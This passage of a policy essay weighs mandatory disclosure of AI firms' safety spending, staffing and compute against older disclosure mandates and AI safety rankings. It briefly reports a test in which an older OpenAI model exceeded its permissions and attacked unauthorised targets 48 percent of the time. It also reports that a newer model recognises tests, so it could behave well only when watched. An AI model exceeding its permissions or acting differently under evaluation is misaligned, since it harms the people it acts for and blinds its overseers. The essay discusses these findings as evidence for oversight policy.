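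Grades may still have made kitchens cleaner. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the earlier findings that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to hygiene. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35 percent more restaurants in the city earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. But more A grades are weak evidence of less food poisoning, because inspectors can become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scores in New York. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems with how officials designed and ran the grading systems.

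### Too few catastrophes to count

The dispute over Los Angeles also shows how hard it is to measure an effect on rare events. Between 1995 and 1999, hospitals in the county admitted an average of only 213 people a year with salmonella, so one outbreak could change the number sharply. In 2014, an outbreak linked to a poultry company put about 186 Californians in hospital, nearly a fifth of the state's usual annual total for food poisoning.

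Ho and colleagues discovered the problem while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospital admissions varied so much by chance that the trial would probably have missed even a 20 percent reduction. They explained in an earlier version of their paper that a few outbreaks caused the vast majority of admissions. Methods that avoided false alarms could not reliably detect even a substantial effect.

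Catastrophes caused by AI would be much rarer than food poisoning. Suppose five companies each have a 1 percent chance each year of causing one. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is 78 percent. If a disclosure rule halved each company's risk, that chance would rise to 88 percent. No catastrophe is the most likely result in either case, so lawmakers could learn almost nothing from five years without one about whether the rule had worked. Even one catastrophe could be too many, and at the original level of risk, lawmakers would have to wait about 200 years to expect ten.

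The best reason to publish safety spending and staffing, even though their link to safety is uncertain, is that lawmakers can see those figures before anything goes wrong. Lawmakers could also count smaller failures, which happen more often, or use tests designed to provoke failures.

Companies already publish some test results of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorised target 48 percent of the time when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Such a test can reveal a large difference between two models in an afternoon, which a count of catastrophes cannot do.

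But OpenAI designed the test and chose to publish the result, and Astra can often tell when it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release, thought this made its own results much less informative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 1 percent of tests. If its successor recognised every test, that rate would fall to zero, even if the successor misbehaved just as often in real tasks.

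## What separates the mandates that worked from those that were gamed

Nobody has seen how AI companies would respond if they had to publish their safety spending or staffing, so the six older mandates are the best guide.

| Mandate | What it made public | Who checked | Who acted | What improved | Main ways of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home staffing | Nursing hours per resident, as star ratings | Almost nobody until 2018, then CMS through payroll records | Families and managers | Fewer days without a registered nurse, but little clear gain in health | Extra shifts around inspections, inflated hours |
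| Charity overhead | Spending on programmes, administration and fundraising | Outside accountants, rarely the IRS | Donors, funders and raters | Little, as far as researchers can tell | Reporting fundraising as zero or as programme work |
| Insurers' spending ratios | Share of premiums spent on care, with a legal floor | Federal examiners | The government, through compulsory rebates | Ratios rose about 7 points, mainly through higher claims | Counting overhead as quality improvement, overestimating claims |
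| British pay gaps | Men's and women's pay, by one formula | A regulator that queried a few dozen reports a year | Employers, under press attention | The gap narrowed by about a fifth as men's pay grew more slowly | Implausible figures, leaving out partners |
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical released | The EPA, partly through air monitors | Investors, managers and neighbours | Some real reductions, smaller than the reported 45 percent | Poor estimates, slipping below reporting thresholds |
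| Mine safety | Citations, serious orders and deaths | Government inspectors | Investors and executives | Citations fell 11 percent and injuries 13 percent | Little sign of any, though contractors' citations stay out |

### When improving is cheaper than relabelling

A company that wants a better figure can improve what the figure measures or change how it counts. In the older cases, companies seem to have usually chosen whichever was easier. Before 2018, a nursing home could raise its rating by adding shifts for two weeks. Once CMS used payroll records, a home that wanted to cheat had to falsify the accounts it used to pay its staff, and scheduling a nurse was often easier.

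Five conditions made gaming harder or improvement more rewarding. The first is a fixed definition that leaves little of the figure to judgement. Quality improvement, the vaguest part of an insurer's ratio, made up only about 1 percent of premiums, whereas many charities used guesswork to divide their salaries, a far larger item. AI companies are closer to the charities, because the choice of definition alone could move a developer's safety share from 4 to 20 percent.

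Mandates also work better when organisations keep the underlying records for other purposes and an outsider checks them. Either condition helps much less without the other. Charities' outside accountants often had no usable records of staff time to check, whereas mine inspectors write the citations themselves.

The fourth condition is an audience able to act, which can encourage both improvement and cheating. Charities hid their overhead because donors cared a great deal about it. An audience may also have a figure and the power to act on it but care about something else. American listed companies must publish the ratio of their chief executive's pay to their median employee's, and shareholders vote on executive pay. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, reports that only 2 percent of companies lost such a vote in 2022, and that in those cases shareholders mostly objected that pay depended too little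 on performance, not that it was too high.

The last condition is a penalty for false reports, which would have to be large for AI companies. Suppose a developer wants to report $300 million more in safety spending. Doing the work would cost $300 million, while relabelling other spending as safety would cost almost nothing. If an auditor caught relabelling half the time, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to make the real work cheaper on average. California's maximum fine for breaking a promise in a published safety framework is $1 million, so most of the deterrence would have to come from fear of scandal and personal liability.

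### Where the cases conflict

Britain's gender pay-gap rule made employers calculate the gap from payroll data using a common formula, but the regulator checked few reports and fined nobody. The gap narrowed anyway, probably because employers could narrow it by giving men smaller raises, which saved money. More safety research would cost AI companies money, so an AI rule with equally light enforcement would probably achieve less.

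The insurers' rule had detailed definitions, federal examiners and compulsory refunds. It changed the reported ratio more than any pure disclosure mandate changed the figure it covered, yet premiums hardly fell. Meeting all five conditions makes a figure more trustworthy, but companies can still improve an accurate figure in a way that does the public little good.

The evidence is also mixed on whether the public needs to see the figures. Danish employers narrowed their pay gaps although only their staff received the reports, while a similar Austrian law had no measurable effect. Mine safety improved after companies gave investors facts that were already public. Whether the figures reach people managers listen to may matter more than how many people see them.

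Six mandates are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since some conditions changed together. For example, CMS began using payroll data in its ratings in the same year that it introduced the penalty for missing nurses.

### How money, headcount and compute score

An AI rule would meet some of these conditions better than others, depending on what companies had to report.

| Condition | Money | Headcount | Compute |
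|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Poor: many costs serve several purposes | Poor: people divide their time, and AI does some of the work | Fair: chip-hours are easy to count, but some jobs have mixed purposes |
| Records kept for other purposes | Fair: accounts show spending but have no line for safety | Fair: payroll shows who works at the company, not on what | Good: the company needs job logs to run its chips, though the logs may not give a purpose |
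| Outside check | Fair: accountants audit the total, not the safety share | Fair: an auditor could interview a sample of staff | Fair: evaluators could inspect a sample of jobs |
| Audience able to act | Good: investors and lawmakers understand money | Good: recruits and staff understand it at once | Fair: few people outside the field can interpret chip-hours |
| Penalties for false reports | Good if the figure is in a financial report | Good if the figure is in a financial report | Good if the figure is in a financial report |

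Compute scores slightly better than the other two because every job leaves a record, though it still misses work that needs few chips.

Employees can check a headcount more easily than a compute figure, an advantage the table leaves out. Safety researchers know their colleagues, so if a company claimed 300 of them when it had 100, those 100 could tell the figure was false. An ordinary researcher can't see how the company divides all its chips and would have more trouble spotting a false compute figure. A law protecting employees who report false headcounts would strengthen this check.

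Money is the only measure that can combine salaries, chips and payments to outside testers. But a spending total has the same problems as measures of staffing and computing, because the company must first decide which people and computing jobs count as safety work.

### The forecast that companies would spend more

There are so few frontier AI developers that the press could easily report which one came last, and journalists already cover less precise comparisons. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded AI companies in December 2025, Fortune named three of the worst performers, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, in a headline (Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*). A company would find it harder to dismiss its own audited figure as opinion than a panel's grade.

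Recruits may matter even more than the press, as Amodei's account of hiring at Anthropic suggests. An insurer can lose ten customers with little effect, but a developer with 100 safety researchers would lose a tenth of its team if ten left for a rival with twice its safety share. It would also have to report the smaller number the next year, when the people it hopes to hire as replacements could see it.

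Mandatory disclosure would also let outsiders check promises such as OpenAI's 20 percent commitment. A company with a high share could use the figures to advertise a lead that rivals could not easily deny.

The older mandates suggest that disclosure would increase safety spending modestly. American factories cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9 percent after they had to report them, mine injuries fell by 13 percent, and the British pay gap narrowed by 19 percent. If the share of an AI company's research budget spent on safety rose from 6 percent by similar proportions, it would reach between 6.5 and 7.1 percent. On a $10 billion budget, that would add roughly $50 million to $115 million a year. The comparison is rough, because those mandates reduced something harmful instead of increasing something useful. Companies in a field this small and closely watched might respond more strongly, but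 a rise to 25 percent would far exceed anything disclosure alone achieved elsewhere.

### The forecast that the figures would mislead

Companies would have the most freedom in their first report, because readers would have no earlier figure to compare it with. A sensible finance department would choose the broadest definition of safety work it could defend, which would make the first figure look better. Later reports might then use the same definition consistently and still describe much less safety work than readers imagined.

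Since the 2015 financial year, India has required companies above a certain size to spend 2 percent of their average profit on social causes or explain why they did not. One executive told Columbia Business School that boards now discuss "not about what we do, but does it count". *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) found that covered companies also became less likely to advertise. Some may have replaced advertising with social spending that served the same purpose. An AI company could similarly replace ordinary product testing with tests that counted as safety.

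Differences in how companies are organised would also make their safety spending harder to compare. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its connected nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with a core focus on AI resilience, which includes independent testing and basic safety research. Counting the foundation's spending would give OpenAI an item that most rivals lack, but excluding it would leave out money that may make AI safer. Mistral, a French developer, releases its models' weights so that customers can add their own controls. It could report low spending on filters and monitoring because its customers pay for them, or because nobody does.

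Even accurate ratios can hide how much companies spend:

| | Research budget | Safety share | Safety spending | Other research per dollar of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller developer | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | $9 |
| Larger developer | $20 billion | 3% | $600 million | $32 |

The smaller developer would rank first by share, with 10 percent against 3 percent, and the larger one would rank first by amount, with $600 million against $100 million. Which ranking is fairer depends on what the money buys. A method for detecting deception may work on many models, so $600 million can produce more useful knowledge than $100 million whatever the company's size. But a company that builds more powerful systems needs more testing and monitoring, and the larger developer spends much less on safety for each dollar it spends on other research. A newspaper that printed only the percentages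 would omit the sixfold difference in safety spending.

Misleading figures could do more harm than no figures. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already worry about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than rivals' although they differ little on the largest risks. Companies could use an official-looking figure for the share of spending or staff they devote to safety to support such claims.

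Both forecasts could come true at the same company, which might add $100 million of real safety research and relabel another $300 million of existing work as safety. Readers could distinguish the new research from the relabelled work if the law required separate figures for narrow categories. If the total safety share rose by three percentage points while alignment and testing research stayed the same, relabelling would be the likely explanation, unless the company had started new work in another category.

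### Whether the leaders would relax

A company that learns it is above average might decide it can do less. The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of household electricity use, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007). The researchers left notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, giving each household's electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Half the households, chosen at random, also got a hand-drawn face, happy if they had used less than average and sad if they had used more.

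Among users who got only the numbers, the 64 heavy users cut their consumption by an average of 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but the 79 light users increased theirs by an average of 0.89. The increases cancelled about 90 percent of the savings. Light users who also got a happy face hardly changed their consumption.

Part of the movement towards the average could have been chance, since a household that uses unusually little electricity in one fortnight tends to use more in the next. Every group received a note, so the researchers could not measure this effect directly. But chance should have affected the light users whose notes had happy faces just as much, and their use rose by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours.

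The effect did not reappear on a larger scale. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) reports on randomised experiments in which the company Opower sent letters to households across the United States, covering 600,000 homes in all. Average use fell by 2 percent, with a drop of 6.3 percent among the heaviest-using tenth and 0.3 percent among the lightest-using tenth. Allcott also found that the marks of approval did little to keep light users from increasing their consumption. The letters may have worked differently from the notes in San Marcos, but the larger study is better evidence of how such comparisons usually affect people.

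People may also ignore a comparison with a group they do not identify with. In a 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues described a later analysis of the Opower data in which some politically conservative heavy users increased their consumption after receiving the letters. An AI company that thinks its rivals exaggerate the dangers might likewise be proud of a low safety share.

Before 1934, American companies almost never published what they paid their executives. Congress hoped that mandatory disclosure would embarrass them into paying less. Mas (2016), in *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?*, followed more than 350 listed firms through the change. Companies that had paid their chief executives little for their size and industry raised pay towards the average, while generous companies mostly did not cut it. Pay fell steeply only above the 98th percentile. This happened during the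 Depression, so disclosure may not have been the only cause. Later evidence is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) describes research in which easier access to company filings did help restrain chief executives' pay, possibly at some cost to shareholders.

Disclosure probably pushed executive pay up because underpaid chief executives had good reason to point to better-paid rivals, while few people inside generous companies had a reason to press for cuts. At an AI company with a low safety share, safety researchers would similarly point to rivals with higher shares. But at a company with a high share, other teams that wanted the chips could point to the average to argue for a cut.

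India's 2 percent rule is a closer parallel because it concerns spending on a public good. Dharmapala and Khanna compared 55 of the largest companies before and after it took effect. The 45 that had spent less than 2 percent of profit raised their average from about 0.8 to 1.5 percent, while the ten at or above 2 percent cut theirs from about 2.7 to 2.2 percent. Total spending still rose from 30.6 billion to 35.6 billion rupees, but the ten companies' cuts offset 40 percent of the increase from the other 45. The sample is small and has no comparison group, but Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) also found, in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, that companies that had given voluntarily spent less once the law applied to them.

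One explanation is that giving no longer set a company apart once every company had to do it. Another is that 2 percent came to look like the right amount. The effect may not have lasted. *Should CSR be compulsory for companies?*, from The Daily Brief by Zerodha, reports that two-thirds of companies now spend more than 2 percent. India introduced financial penalties for underspending in 2021, which may have encouraged companies to spend more than required to avoid falling short. American insurers above their minimum also showed little sign of cutting back.

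Lawmakers could reduce the danger that the leading company will cut its share if they published a benchmark higher than any company's current share. If four developers reported 3, 4, 6 and 11 percent, the average would be 6 percent and the leader would look generous. It would still look far behind a benchmark of 25 percent, but a benchmark of 8 percent might lead it to cut.

Leading AI companies are already willing to do less on safety when their rivals do less. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to specified dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies might not treat safety spending the same way, since a pause is a far bigger sacrifice than a slightly larger safety team.

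### Whether rankings have moved AI companies so far

The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a trial of public comparison in this industry. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored seven of those companies a year earlier. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

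| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

Six of the seven improved, but the average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. Of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 edition and the latest one, only Meta improved and four fell. Fortune's headline that winter named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and the last two were among those that fell. Over a longer period, the leaders have improved. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the five other companies D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have a C.

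The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions, so small changes in scores mean little. Companies also had other reasons to improve. According to the 2026 report, five of them published or updated safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, so a company could gain credit without changing how it develops AI.

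In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half the companies had answered it. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, but participation has grown. Five companies responded in 2026, although xAI, for the first time, did not. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are well known for worrying about advanced AI, which gives companies with low grades an easy objection. Mistral, which came last, said the method penalised open models.

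A second ranking gives clearer evidence that companies will publish more when someone asks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators that year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average then fell to about 41. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

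Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If they treated safety spending the same way, a mandate would do most for the companies at the bottom and little for those already near the average.

Neither ranking has prompted the leading companies to publish their safety headcount. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in its safety research teams, counting each person only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products.
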